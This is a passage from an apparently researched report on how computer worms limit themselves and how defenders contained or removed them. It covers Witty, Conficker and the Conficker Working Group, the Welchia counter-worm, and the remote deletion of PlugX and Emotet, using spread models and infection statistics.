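### Witty, which damaged its own hosts

A worm can also limit itself by destroying the machines it runs on. Witty did this in March 2004, although its author almost certainly did not intend the damage as a limit. The worm exploited a flaw in security software from Internet Security Systems, one day after the flaw became public. Like Slammer, it needed only one packet to infect a machine. Each copy sent 20,000 packets to random addresses, tried to overwrite a small, randomly chosen part of a disk, and then repeated both steps.

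Colleen Shannon and David Moore measured the Witty outbreak for CAIDA, a research group in San Diego. They estimated that the worm infected about 12,000 hosts, nearly every vulnerable one, and peaked in about 45 minutes. Half of the hosts had stopped sending worm traffic within 12 hours.

The damage was far too slow to stop the spread. At the average rate that Shannon and Moore measured, 357 packets a second, a copy completed a cycle in just under a minute. But many of its attempts to damage a disk failed, and a small overwritten area might contain nothing important. Meanwhile

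K = 357 × 12,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.001 per second

or about 3.6 new hosts an hour. For the outbreak to shrink from the start, hosts would have had to fail after less than 17 minutes on average. If half of them failed every 12 hours, each early copy could have infected about 60 others first. The real margin was probably wider. The outbreak peaked sooner than this K implies, and some of the silent hosts had owners who had simply disconnected them.

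The destruction did shorten the outbreak after its peak. A ruined machine could not send packets, and its owner could hardly overlook the problem, whereas a server infected with Slammer could run unnoticed for years. But destroying machines would have been a harmful and ineffective way to protect other people's computers, because it removed only machines the worm had already infected.

### Does unreliable information explain the failures?

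| Limit | Information needed | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red: spread only from the 1st to the 19th | Date on the host's clock | Some clocks were wrong, and the rule allowed a new start each month | Stopped on 20 July 2001, returned on 1 August |
| Code Red II: end date | Date on the host's clock | Nothing that revived the worm | Died out on 1 October 2001 |
| Stuxnet: three computers per USB drive | Number of computers the drive had infected | No cap on drives, generations or network routes | About 100,000 hosts |
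| Stuxnet: stop date | Date on the host's clock | Came two years after discovery | Should have ended new infections in June 2012 |
| Stuxnet: target test for sabotage | Equipment connected to the host | No known failure | Infected far more hosts than it could sabotage |
| WannaCry: quit if a web address answers | An answer over the network | Some networks blocked it, and altered versions ignored it | Stopped most of the original outbreak |
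| WannaCry: stop scanning after 24 hours | Time since the copy started | Restarting the host reset it | Little effect |
| Witty: disk damage (not meant as a limit) | None | Much slower than infection | About 12,000 hosts |

Some of these failures occurred because the limit depended on an unreliable clock, network or reply. Code Red probably survived until August because some computers' clocks were wrong, and WannaCry kept spreading on networks where no reply could reach it. The Morris worm's presence check failed largely because replies came late or not at all.

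But Code Red II also relied on clocks that nobody had checked, and it stopped. Stuxnet capped the number of infections from each USB drive, and there is no sign that it miscounted, but a cap on each drive could not limit the total. More reliable information would not have helped with Witty either.

Whether a limit works seems to depend more on what happens after it fails on a few hosts. When a wrong clock lets one copy escape an end date, the next copy usually lands on a host with a correct clock and quits. But if someone removes a stop signal from the code, every copy made from that version also lacks it, so a single altered copy can start a new outbreak. By this reasoning, a permanent end date can work despite many wrong clocks, while one successful alteration is enough to defeat a stop signal as long as vulnerable hosts remain.

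The effect of missing information also depends on what the code does by default. WannaCry carried on when it got no answer, so any network fault that blocked the answer let it keep spreading. The Xerox worms came to follow the opposite rule, so a segment that had trouble receiving reports deleted itself. Someone who wants a worm to spread has little reason to adopt that rule, because ordinary network faults would keep deleting copies. Stuxnet's developers loosened its limits on spreading when the early version apparently did not achieve enough.

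### Worms that stopped quietly

These cases probably make limits look less effective than they are. Researchers study worms that spread widely or cause damage, and they have little reason to analyze one that stops early, after infecting a few hundred machines. Stuxnet 0.5, for example, had been in a scanning service's collection since 2007, but Symantec did not publish an analysis until 2013, and only because later versions had made the family famous.

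Welchia and one version of Conficker, a worm of 2008 and 2009, deleted themselves on schedule. These cases, together with Code Red II, suggest that a fixed end date is the most dependable limit that worms have carried, provided that nobody alters the code. All three worms still infected a great many machines before their end dates.

Some limits may also seem more effective than they were because nobody checked whether they worked. Analysts can read an end date in a worm's code and announce in advance when it will stop, but few people keep counting infected machines after that date.

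## Why was Conficker contained but never eradicated?

Defenders contained Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, by taking over the web addresses where its copies checked for new code. This kept the worm's operators from using most of the machines they had infected. But the copies could keep spreading without new instructions, and taking over the addresses did not remove them from infected machines. Nearly a million machines still had the worm six years later, and specialists were still finding it in industrial plants in 2026.

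### Two sets of names

Conficker had five main versions, and the name "Conficker C" can refer to either of two. In February 2009, analysts at SRI International, a research institute in California, named a modest revision of version B "B++", while Microsoft called it C. A much more important version, which SRI called C and Microsoft called D, followed within weeks. SRI International's *Conficker Diary* (2009) dates its first use of "B++" to 18 February and of "C" to 8 March.

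| SRI's name | Microsoft's name | First seen | How it infected new machines | How it received new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 21 November 2008 | A flaw in Windows | 250 web addresses a day |
| B | B | 29 December 2008 | The same flaw, weak passwords, USB drives | 250 different addresses a day |
| B++ | C | Mid-February 2009 | As B | As B, or directly, without a web address |
| C | D | Late February or early March 2009 | It did not | 500 addresses a day out of 50,000, or direct links between hosts |
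| E | E | 7 April 2009 | The same flaw | Direct links between hosts |

The version names below are SRI's, because most of the defenders used them. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, also uses them, although its table of versions includes some of Microsoft's names.

### How the worm spread

Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw four weeks before the worm appeared. In January 2009 the security company Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it. For most of 20 November 2008, SRI's monitoring system recorded about 3,000 infected computers an hour, only slightly more than older malicious programs usually produced. The hourly count began to rise at 6 pm and reached 115,000 by 9 am the next morning, doubling on average in under three hours.

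A programming error kept the worm from reaching most of the Internet directly. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, report that copies picking addresses at random could generate fewer than a quarter of all addresses. Slammer had a similar fault, but its copies missed different addresses and so made up for one another's gaps, whereas every copy of Conficker missed the same ones. The error should not have slowed Conficker's early growth, because a scan inside that quarter was about as likely to hit a vulnerable machine as a scan anywhere else. But a machine at any other address could catch the worm only by another route, such as from another machine on its local network.

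Version B could also copy itself onto USB drives, and into shared folders after trying more than 240 common passwords. Neither route used the Windows flaw, so version B could infect patched machines. Porras and colleagues thought these additions largely explained its success. By early February they estimated that nearly 1 million addresses were active with version A and nearly 3 million with version B.

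Version B was also harder to remove because it disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs and blocked security companies' websites. In the spread model, it both raised the infection rate, K, and lowered the removal rate, δ.

### A limit that protected one country

Version A quit if the host had a Ukrainian keyboard layout, and it skipped Internet addresses located in Ukraine. Some analysts inferred that the author had ties to the country and wanted to avoid breaking its laws.

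The keyboard test used only information on the host, but the address test needed a location database that each copy downloaded from a company's website. Version A had more trouble spreading after the company moved the file, apparently because copies could no longer download it. WannaCry, by contrast, spread when it could not get a response from the web address it checked.

Conficker's creators soon removed the weakness by building the database into version B, and part of the limit by dropping the keyboard test. Any protection version A had given Ukraine did not last. The country later had 419 networks with infected machines, behind only Russia and the United States, according to Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP*.

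### A new list of addresses every day

Earlier botnets usually called a few dozen fixed web addresses, which defenders learned to block. Conficker's hosts called different addresses each day:

1. A copy obtained the current date from a major website, such as a search engine.
2. It put the date into a fixed formula, which produced 250 addresses made of random-looking letters and an ending such as .com or .org.
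3. It tried the addresses and downloaded a file if one of them offered it.
4. It checked whether the file carried the authors' digital signature. If so, it ran the file. If not, it discarded it.

Copies of version A tried the generated addresses every three hours, and copies of version B every two. The operators could work out the addresses in advance and needed to register only one to reach the infected machines. Defenders who had reverse-engineered the worm could work out the same list, but they had to secure every address on it.

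A defender who registered one of Conficker's addresses could see which machines called it, but the signature check prevented the defender from sending them a program to remove the worm. A digital signature uses two related keys. Conficker's creators kept the private key, which makes signatures, and put the public key, which can only check them, into every copy of the worm. The check also prevented rival criminals from sending their own programs to infected machines.

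Morris had feared that outsiders would imitate the signal that made his worm's copies quit, and he weakened his presence check to prevent it. Conficker's authors had a better solution, a channel that worked only for them. They could have ordered the copies they reached to delete themselves, and there is no sign that they ever did. (Whether outsiders should delete a worm from other people's machines is a separate question, which the signature made harder to act on.)

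### Registering the addresses first

The security company FireEye had tried the same defense in late 2008 against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. It registered the addresses for about two weeks but could not afford to continue, and the operators regained control.

The effort against Conficker nearly had the same problem. Versions A and B together produced 500 addresses a day, and a small company, Support Intelligence, was registering them largely at its own expense. In *Conficker Summary and Review*, Piscitello (2010) writes that others involved considered this "fundamentally unsustainable". He worked for ICANN, which coordinates the Internet's system of names. At a meeting in Atlanta on 3 February 2009, ICANN and the companies that run .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed that they would block the addresses, and ICANN waived its fees.

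Version B also used three country endings, including China's .cn. The Chinese authorities agreed quickly, though the defenders had expected difficulty there. On 12 February the defenders publicly announced their group, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's authors. By then the group had secured every address for the next ten days. It pointed them at sinkholes and collected the sinkhole data at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

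Some of the generated addresses already belonged to someone. Infected computers were due to contact one owned by Southwest Airlines on 13 March. The airline redirected it to a sinkhole before millions of requests could overload its website. The group shut down a few legitimate sites by mistake and restored them when their owners complained.

The work left almost no room for error. Between the Atlanta meeting and the end of March, versions A and B generated about 28,000 addresses. The group missed two of these, on 10 and 17 March, according to one passage of the Rendon Group's history, or three according to another. Even with three misses, it secured 99.99% of the addresses. The operators still moved nearly a million computers to version C in March, partly through the missed addresses.

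### From 500 addresses to 50,000

Version C was written to defeat the Working Group. From 1 April 2009, it generated 50,000 domain names a day under at least 110 top-level domains, most of them country codes. The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 national registries to block these meaningless names. Most agreed. A few said blocking them would break their country's rules, and some would not block a name without a court order.

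The larger number of addresses made defenders' mistakes more likely but less harmful. Each host tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 addresses, so, as Symantec pointed out, a single address that defenders missed would reach about 1% of the hosts that day. To reach half of the hosts in one day, the operators would have needed about 69 addresses, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about one half. With version A, one address could in principle have reached every online host.

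Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 addresses were a decoy meant to exhaust them. Version C also introduced a more serious threat. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) describes how its hosts searched for one another and passed new code directly between them. The operators could give a signed file to a few hosts and let it spread to the rest, even if the web addresses were blocked.

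Newspapers and television predicted a disaster for 1 April, although the group had told reporters that version C would merely start contacting its new addresses that day. No disaster occurred. The Rendon Group says that defenders had blocked all the addresses for that day, which is hard to reconcile with the refusals it reports elsewhere.

### The version that did not spread

Version C had no code for infecting new machines. It reached a host only as an update to an earlier version, so it was not a worm by the definition used here. Its creators' reason is unknown, but they may have wanted to avoid attention, since a host that is not scanning for victims is harder to notice.

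Its decline shows how much the spreading mattered. More than a million addresses showed signs of version C in April 2009, and between 300,000 and 400,000 did in early December. That is a halving about every five months. Versions A and B, which could still spread, stayed at roughly 6 million addresses. If owners were cleaning or replacing those machines at the same rate, about 26,000 a day must have dropped out and as many new infections taken their place. Symantec's estimate in May 2009 was 50,000 infections a day, including repeated ones, so the two figures roughly agree. (The comparison is not exact, because addresses are not machines and different versions may have had different kinds of victims.)

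### Conficker E removes itself

On 7 April 2009 the operators used the direct links to send out version E. It installed Waledac, a program for sending spam, and a fake antivirus program designed to get people to pay for protection. Version E also resumed spreading through the Windows flaw. It was programmed to delete itself on 3 May.

The expiry date applied only to version E, which deleted itself but left version C on the host, still able to receive signed code. The operators lost only the extra spreading. Many analysts took version E's month-long run as a sign that the operators had rented the botnet to another criminal group.

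The fake antivirus program sold for $50 to $100. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought it, and that in 2011 police in several countries arrested members of the $72 million operation behind it. Those sales cannot all have come through Conficker, because that would have required nearly every owner of a machine with version C to pay. The total probably includes people who came across the program elsewhere.

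### The Working Group's own verdict

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group. All but one considered the group at least a qualified success in slowing the worm and keeping its author from using the botnet for a serious attack. They were much harsher about the effort to clean infected machines, which some called an "absolute" or "complete" failure. One thought the group should never have attempted it, because it was impossible. Others wished they had started earlier and dealt with Internet providers more systematically.

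To clean the infected machines, the group would have had to reach millions of owners, most of whom only their own Internet provider could identify. Blocking an address required persuading only one registry, and three companies ran the five domain endings that version A used. The group consisted of volunteers, many with other full-time jobs, and its mailing list had at least 300 members by late March. One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", though the government funded SRI's research.

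The group's claim of success also needs qualifying. Its members were judging their own work and could not know what the operators would otherwise have done. The operators could use the direct links in version C throughout, but are only known to have used them to send out version E. Several members said a determined author would eventually have found a gap in the blocking. The publicity may have scared the operators off, or they may have had no larger plan. The blocking did keep them from controlling most hosts, those with versions A and B, after March, but there was no attack partly because the operators chose not to launch one.

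### How slowly the infections declined

The sinkholes kept recording connections from infected machines, which gave Asghari and colleagues an unusually clean measure of how fast people remove a worm. The operators had abandoned the botnet, and the patch and removal tools had been available since early 2009, so later changes in the number of infections mostly reflected what owners and their Internet providers did.

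Their data ran from February 2009 to September 2014. They selected 62 countries, counted the different addresses that called from each one in an average hour, and divided by the number of broadband subscribers. They then fitted a curve to each country's figures in two parts. The first was the S-shaped growth of the spread model. The second, after a peak of height H, was exponential decline:

infected hosts = H·e^(−γt)

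Here t is the number of weeks since the peak and γ is the rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009 per week, equivalent to a fall of 37% a year or a halving every 77 weeks. In the slowest countries the fall was about 23% a year, and in the fastest it was over 50%.

The peaks clustered around the end of 2010, two years after the worm appeared and well over a year after the Working Group had contained the botnet. Blocking the addresses had not lowered K, and the worm kept spreading until it ran short of vulnerable machines.

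Countries differed far more in their peak infection levels, which ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers to more than 1%, than in their rates of decline. Part of the difference in peaks came from how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. After adjusting for that, Asghari and colleagues found that a country's rate of unlicensed software and its general development of computing and communications together explained 78% of the remaining variation. Countries with a high rate of unlicensed software had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with a low rate. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off updates because they fear an update will disable the software. However, these comparisons between countries cannot show that piracy caused the difference.

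### Did national clean-up programs help?

Several countries had programs in which Internet providers told customers about infections and helped to remove them. Asghari and colleagues counted Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands among these countries, and Finland had run a similar scheme since 2005. The researchers found no visible effect of the programs on the growth, peak or decline of Conficker infections. For the rate of decline, the p-value was 0.54, so if the programs did nothing, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance more than half the time.

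So few countries ran programs that the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The programs also differed, and much of Germany's response to Conficker came before its center opened in 2010. German and Dutch participants said they had passed the sinkhole data to providers, who may have ignored it because nobody was using the botnet.

One figure in the same study suggests that providers can make a difference. The share of Dutch infections in the networks of consumer Internet providers fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, while the share in most other countries barely changed. If the classification is reliable, the ratio of infections in those networks to infections elsewhere in the Netherlands fell by more than a factor of four. The two largest Dutch providers had started their own programs early. The national comparison could hide their effect because it combined consumer providers'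 customers with everyone else.

Two North American providers told the researchers that notices often failed because some customers repeatedly ignored them and others cleaned their machines, only for them to be reinfected soon after.

Ignoring a contained botnet is risky, because data from the end of 2014 suggest that a Conficker infection is a useful warning that a machine has other problems. At that time, 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous program, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole. The overlap was 6% in a day-by-day comparison, which is less likely to include different machines that had used the same address.

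### What the sinkholes can and cannot count

In 2009, the Conficker sinkholes recorded 223 million different IP addresses, at least 17 times the number of infected computers, which estimates put at 5 million to 13 million. Most of the excess came from computers changing addresses, as in the counts for Code Red. A German internet customer's address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months, so a weekly count of addresses overstated infections in Germany.

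Counting by the hour reduces this error but misses machines that are switched off or do not call during that hour. These omissions have little effect on the measured rate of decline if the missing share stays about the same. Shared addresses and filtering can also make the count too low. Asghari and colleagues left out India, one of the most heavily infected countries, because shared addresses were so common among its providers. They also left out Malaysia because its counts fluctuated for months, probably because of filtering.

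Few worldwide figures were published after about 2015, when DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reported that more than 700,000 infected addresses were still connecting routinely. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports the security company Trend Micro's tally of over 2.5 million infections in 2017, but a yearly total cannot be compared with the number of machines infected at one time. Hong Kong's response team, HKCERT, counted 565 infected addresses there in the first quarter of 2019. No worldwide sinkhole count for 2025 or 2026 seems to be publicly available.

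The measured rates of decline can be used to estimate roughly how many infections remain. If a million machines were infected in September 2014 and the number fell by 37% a year, about 3,000 would still be infected at the end of 2026. At the slower rate of 23% a year, about 40,000 would. Sinkholes would miss many of these, because a machine on a network with no Internet connection cannot reach a sinkhole.

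### Why machines stay infected

Investigators now find the worm on isolated networks. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) describes cases from Dragos, a company that responds to security incidents at industrial sites. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.) The cases come from clients who asked for help, so they show that Conficker is still spreading at some sites but not how common it is. Dragos also sells clean-up services.

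At these sites, some machines stay vulnerable because they are hard to patch or replace. A refinery may still use a control system from 2003 that runs on Windows XP. Replacing it could cost millions and require a long shutdown, and the company that made it may no longer exist. Even an approved patch may have to wait for a shutdown that happens once or twice a year. Current security software often will not run on systems this old.

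Owners of home and office computers could have updated or replaced them but often did not. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so people with infected computers were apparently less likely than average to update or replace them.

USB drives carry the worm to machines it cannot reach over a network. Contractors and technicians use the same drives and laptops at several sites, and one infected drive can start an outbreak on an isolated network. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) concerns an infection found at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany in 2016, more than seven years after the patch.

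Reinfection can undo a clean-up. In 2009, organizations told the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, that cleaned machines were reinfected after a restart. People also saved their files to a USB drive, cleaned the computer, and put the worm back when they plugged in the drive. Carhart and Hoff say that clients sometimes call Dragos only after two or three failed clean-ups. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026*, a blog post about the same work, reports that investigators often find 10 to 70 different worms at one site.

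Finally, many owners notice no harm. Conficker's creators designed it to use little of a machine's capacity, and containment has kept anyone from instructing most copies to do more damage. Owners therefore have much less reason to remove it. Carhart and Hoff warn that the worm can still overload old networks and crash aging machines, but that a badly planned clean-up can do more harm than the infection by stopping production or endangering people. One of the three options they give sites is to leave the worm in place, record the decision and monitor the risk.

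## Can outsiders switch off or clean up a released worm?

Outsiders can remove a worm from many machines remotely, but none of the attempts described here reached every copy. Outsiders can release a counter-worm, a second worm that removes the first or repairs the flaw it uses, or they can send a deletion command through the channel that the copies use to contact their operator. Deletion commands have worked better, but they miss machines that are offline and fail against worms such as Conficker, whose copies accept only signed files.

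### Welchia against Blaster

Blaster began spreading on 11 August 2003 through a Windows flaw that had become public 26 days earlier. A second worm, called Nachi or Welchia, was discovered on 18 August, according to Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm*. It entered through the same flaw, removed any copy of Blaster it found, and tried to download Microsoft's patch, as Bekker reported in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003). Nachi would delete itself once the date reached 1 January 2004, according to UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*.

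Welchia could also enter through an older flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Neither Bekker nor UC Davis mentions any attempt to patch that flaw, so some of the servers the worm patched may have stayed open to attack.

Before attacking an address, each copy of Welchia sent a ping, a short message that checks whether a machine is there. These pings flooded networks. On 20 August Symantec announced that it had raised its threat rating for Welchia from two to four on a five-point scale. It was receiving reports of severe disruption at large companies, including some where staff could not reach critical systems. ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003) quotes Symantec manager Patrick Evans as saying that the worm was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. UC Davis also warned of random restarts.

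Nobody seems to have measured whether Welchia left the network better off. Symantec saw Blaster infections fall by 15% to 20% in 48 hours, according to InternetNews' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*, but owners were installing the patch themselves at the same time. Some of the fall may also have been Welchia replacing Blaster, which a participant in *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a discussion among network operators, said sometimes happened.

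Welchia's main benefit was that the patches it installed outlasted it, but they did not close the flaw everywhere. Its end date also did not stop other people from reusing its code. In February 2004, a variant called Nachi-B began spreading through the same flaw, The Register reported. It removed a different worm, MyDoom, and could display a message about the atomic bombs of the Second World War.

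### What a counter-worm can and cannot prevent

Counter-worms are attractive because they could in principle clean machines as fast as the original worm infected them. Owners took 77 weeks to halve the number of Conficker infections in a typical country. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed turning a captured worm into an "anti-worm" that removes the original. They found the method effective in simulations based on Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, but described important limitations.

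A small extension of the spread model shows where the method helps. Suppose that both worms find hosts at the same rate K, that the first leaves the flaw open, and that the counter-worm closes it. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable hosts with the first worm and *b* the share with the counter-worm. Then

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a − b) − K·a·b

db/dt = K·b·(1 − a − b) + K·a·b = K·b·(1 − b)

The second equation is the same as the one for a single worm spreading alone, so the counter-worm eventually reaches every host, however far ahead the first worm is. How many infections it prevents depends on the first worm's head start. If the first worm has C copies for every copy of the counter-worm early in the outbreak, it infects a share 1 − ln(1 + C)/C of all hosts over the whole outbreak. The largest share it infects at any one time is (√(1 + C) − 1)/(√(1 + C) + 1).

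The table applies these formulas to Blaster's early doubling time of nine minutes, assuming that each worm starts from one copy.

| Counter-worm released after | Lead of the first worm (C) | Hosts it ever infects | Most it holds at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 31% | 17% |
| 27 minutes | 8 | 73% | 50% |
| 1 hour | about 100 | 95% | 82% |
| 1½ hours | about 1,000 | 99% | 94% |

Welchia came a week late, so it could clean up after Blaster's first wave but not prevent it.

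The model also explains the traffic. Adding the two equations gives dT/dt = K·T·(1 − T), where T = a + b is the total share. The number of hosts scanning for victims therefore follows the same curve as it would with one worm, then stays at its peak until the counter-worm stops. Welchia's end date let it scan for four and a half months. A counter-worm that scanned more slowly would cause less congestion but fall further behind the original worm.

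More detailed models also find that counter-worms can work. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* ranks several active defenses by how well they fight a worm, then compares how many hosts they protect, the total bandwidth used by worm and defense, and the peak scanning rate. Tamimi (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Two Fighting Worms*, treats the two worms as predator and prey. But *On the Performance Evaluation of Encounter-based Worm Interactions Based on Node Characteristics* (2007) explicitly does not address how anyone would produce the patch or the beneficial worm. The model above also assumes that the counter-worm works on every machine it enters.

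### Errors, control and consent

Many of the objections concern that assumption. Ken Dunham, an analyst quoted by InternetNews, said a patch could cause "all sorts of problems" if a computer's administrator did not know about it. The hospitals that Slammer hit had delayed patching because they feared such problems. A counter-worm copies its flaws to every host it can reach, whereas an administrator who installs a bad patch can stop after the first few machines.

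A counter-worm's author also has no reliable way to recall it. It needs the same replication limits as any other worm, and those limits can fail in the same ways. Building counter-worms automatically adds another risk. In the comments on Schneier's *Benevolent Worms* (2005), one reader asked what would stop an attacker from tricking such a system into building and distributing a malicious worm. Worm researcher Nicholas Weaver thought automatic analysis was feasible, but said false alarms made Symantec extremely reluctant to act on the results without human review.

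Another objection is that a counter-worm breaks into machines without their owners' consent. This objection largely disappears when one organization owns all the machines, and *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* suggests using active defenses on such networks first. In 2004, Hewlett-Packard was testing a similar tool that scanned a company's own network for machines that broke its security rules. Seltzer (2004), in *HP Writes Good Worm?*, compared the tool's scanning to that of Slammer and Code Red.

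In *White Worms Don't Work*, Weaver and Ellis (2006) rejected repeated proposals to use worms to fight other worms and update systems. The evidence supports their position for the open Internet. Welchia did what its author apparently intended, but it still obstructed the people doing the same job by hand.

Defenders can get some of the benefit without releasing a second worm. Provos (2004), in *Disabling Worms With Honeypots*, proposed decoy machines that immunize any infected host that attacks them. By the formula used for Slammer, a copy making r random scans a second infects new hosts at the rate K = r·N/2³², where N is the number of vulnerable hosts. It hits one of H decoy addresses at the rate δ = r·H/2³². If every hit on a decoy cures the host, the outbreak shrinks from the start whenever H is greater than N. The scan rate cancels out because a faster worm also hits the decoys sooner.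 Against Code Red, about 360,000 decoy addresses would have been enough, less than 0.01% of all addresses.

*Analysis of Contagion Dynamics with Active Cyber Defenders* (2023) proves a related result for networks in which only some machines actively defend against malware. The threshold that malware must pass to spread rises with the share of active defenders and with their effectiveness. Provos's decoys would still change strangers' computers, and someone would have to prepare the cure before the worm arrived.

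### PlugX and a $7 server address

A deletion command avoids several of these problems because it does not copy itself, and defenders can test it first and stop sending it at any time. The best test so far involved a variant of PlugX, a program more than 15 years old that is used to control other people's computers.

This variant, built around 2020, copies itself to USB drives. It moves the owner's files to a hidden folder and leaves a shortcut in their place. When someone opens the shortcut on another computer, the program shows the files as expected, installs itself on that computer, and infects the next drive plugged in. It is not strictly a worm, because it needs someone to open the shortcut, though its analysts call it one. The US government attributes it to Mustang Panda, a hacking group that it says the Chinese government paid. Szappanos, in *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its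 act on the road*, reported outbreaks in 2022 and 2023 in places as far apart as Papua New Guinea and Ghana.

All these copies contacted one fixed Internet address, and by September 2023 nothing was answering there. Two researchers at the French security company Sekoia obtained the address for $7. Their server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second (Aimé and Meslay, 2024, *Unplugging PlugX*). In six months it recorded requests from 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries. As with Conficker, this total overstates the number of machines, and the daily count of 90,000 to 100,000 is a better guide.

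The copies did not check for a digital signature, so Sekoia could give them orders. It found two ways to clean them:

- A self-delete command, already built into PlugX, removed the program from the computer. One reply was enough, and the same reply worked for every machine. It did nothing to infected USB drives.
- A small program written by Sekoia also cleaned any infected drive that was plugged in at that moment. It deleted the worm's files and moved the owner's files back to where they belonged.

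Sekoia did not want to decide on its own to change computers around the world. The Record reported that Sekoia gave national authorities the choice and let them list the networks where it should answer requests with a deletion command. The lists were necessary because a computer in one country may reach the Internet through another.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that in the French-led operation, 34 countries asked for records of infections on their networks and 22 were interested in deletion, but only ten went through with it. It also reports that Sekoia's server sent 59,475 payloads to 5,539 addresses, mostly using the simpler method. The number of addresses was about 6% of the number that had been contacting the server on a typical day. Each address received an average of nearly 11 payloads, perhaps because several computers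 shared an address or some were reinfected.

The FBI used the self-delete command in the United States with the help of French police, who had access to the server. It asked each machine that contacted the server for its Internet address, then sent the command to those in the country. *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, published by the U.S. Department of Justice in January 2025, puts the number cleaned at about 4,258 computers and networks. It is not clear whether Sekoia's total includes them.

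### Machines and drives out of reach

The server could only reply to a computer that contacted it, so a machine that was switched off or had no Internet connection received nothing. This limit matters especially for PlugX, because its operators designed it to carry files out of isolated networks on USB drives.

This appears to have slowed the American operation, which ran for about 18 weeks and cleaned some 33 machines a day on average. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, filed in December 2024 for the last of nine warrants, reports "a consistent rate of disinfection" since August. If every infected computer had connected daily, the FBI would have removed most copies within days and the rate would then have fallen sharply. Many machines must have connected only occasionally, or been infected from a drive during the operation.

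Infected drives that aren't plugged in are even harder to reach. Sekoia's cleaning program did not stay on the computer, so it could treat only drives that were plugged in when it ran. An infected drive plugged in later could reinfect the computer. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the worm's ability to spread by drive made it "nearly unstoppable".

They also called cleaning drives very intrusive. The program had to rearrange folders and delete files that the worm had collected for its operators. A mistake could have deleted people's own documents, and even a correct deletion could destroy evidence of what the worm had stolen. The self-delete command affected only PlugX's own files and settings, and the FBI had confirmed through testing that it left others alone. The authorities had good reason to prefer it, even though it left a source of reinfection behind.

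### Emotet's removal in 2021

Emotet, a program that spread mainly through malicious emails and installed other criminals' software, was a larger target. In January 2021 police in several countries took over its servers and replaced one of its updates with their own file. Copies that downloaded the file began contacting police servers instead of the criminals'. The police also sent out an uninstaller, set to run at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each machine's clock, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

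SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reports that about one million computers received the update. It gives the same figure for the size of the botnet, so this may not be a count of successful removals. An FBI affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) says that more than 45,000 computers in the United States appeared to be infected, but only about 2,000 had received the police file by 19 February, after more than three weeks. As with PlugX, a computer had to be on and contacting the server to receive the file.

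Jennifer Walker explained in *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) that the uninstaller stopped Emotet from starting again but left behind some of its files and any other malware Emotet had brought in. A criminal could therefore still control a machine that no longer ran Emotet.

### Who may change a stranger's computer?

In the United States, the FBI relied on a rule of criminal procedure that lets one judge authorize remote searches of computers if they were damaged without authorization and are in at least five judicial districts. The FBI treated PlugX as the thing to be seized, so deleting it counted as carrying out the search warrant. The warrant did not allow agents to copy the contents of people's files.

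Owners learned of the deletion only afterwards, through their Internet providers and public notices. The FBI asked for this delay because early publicity might have led the hackers to change the program. Rules elsewhere are less settled, and BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials* mentions a debate over whether German law permitted the Emotet removal.

Readers of Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) disagreed about the ethics of the deletion. One would have allowed it only in an emergency, and did not think an infection that had lasted for years was an emergency. Another thought deletion was needed because cutting off an infected customer's connection would disable every device in the house and leave the computer infected.

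The second position is stronger in this case because doing nothing was dangerous. PlugX's operators had stopped answering, but anyone else who acquired the $7 address could have commanded every copy that connected to it. The removal command was also narrow and used a function the program already had. The argument is weaker for cleaning USB drives, where a mistake could destroy personal files, and much weaker for counter-worms.

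### Four conditions, and the operations of 2026

Deleting copies remotely requires a working channel to them, a command they will accept, legal authority to send it, and hosts that are online. WannaCry's stop signal had fewer requirements because each new copy checked for it. The table compares four programs that remained under someone's control.

| Program | Channel open to outsiders | Would copies accept deletion? | Result |
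|---|---|---|---|
| PlugX variant | Yes, one server address | Yes, with no signature needed | Partly removed, in countries that agreed |
| Emotet | Yes, once police held its servers | Yes, as an update | Uninstaller sent to about one million computers |
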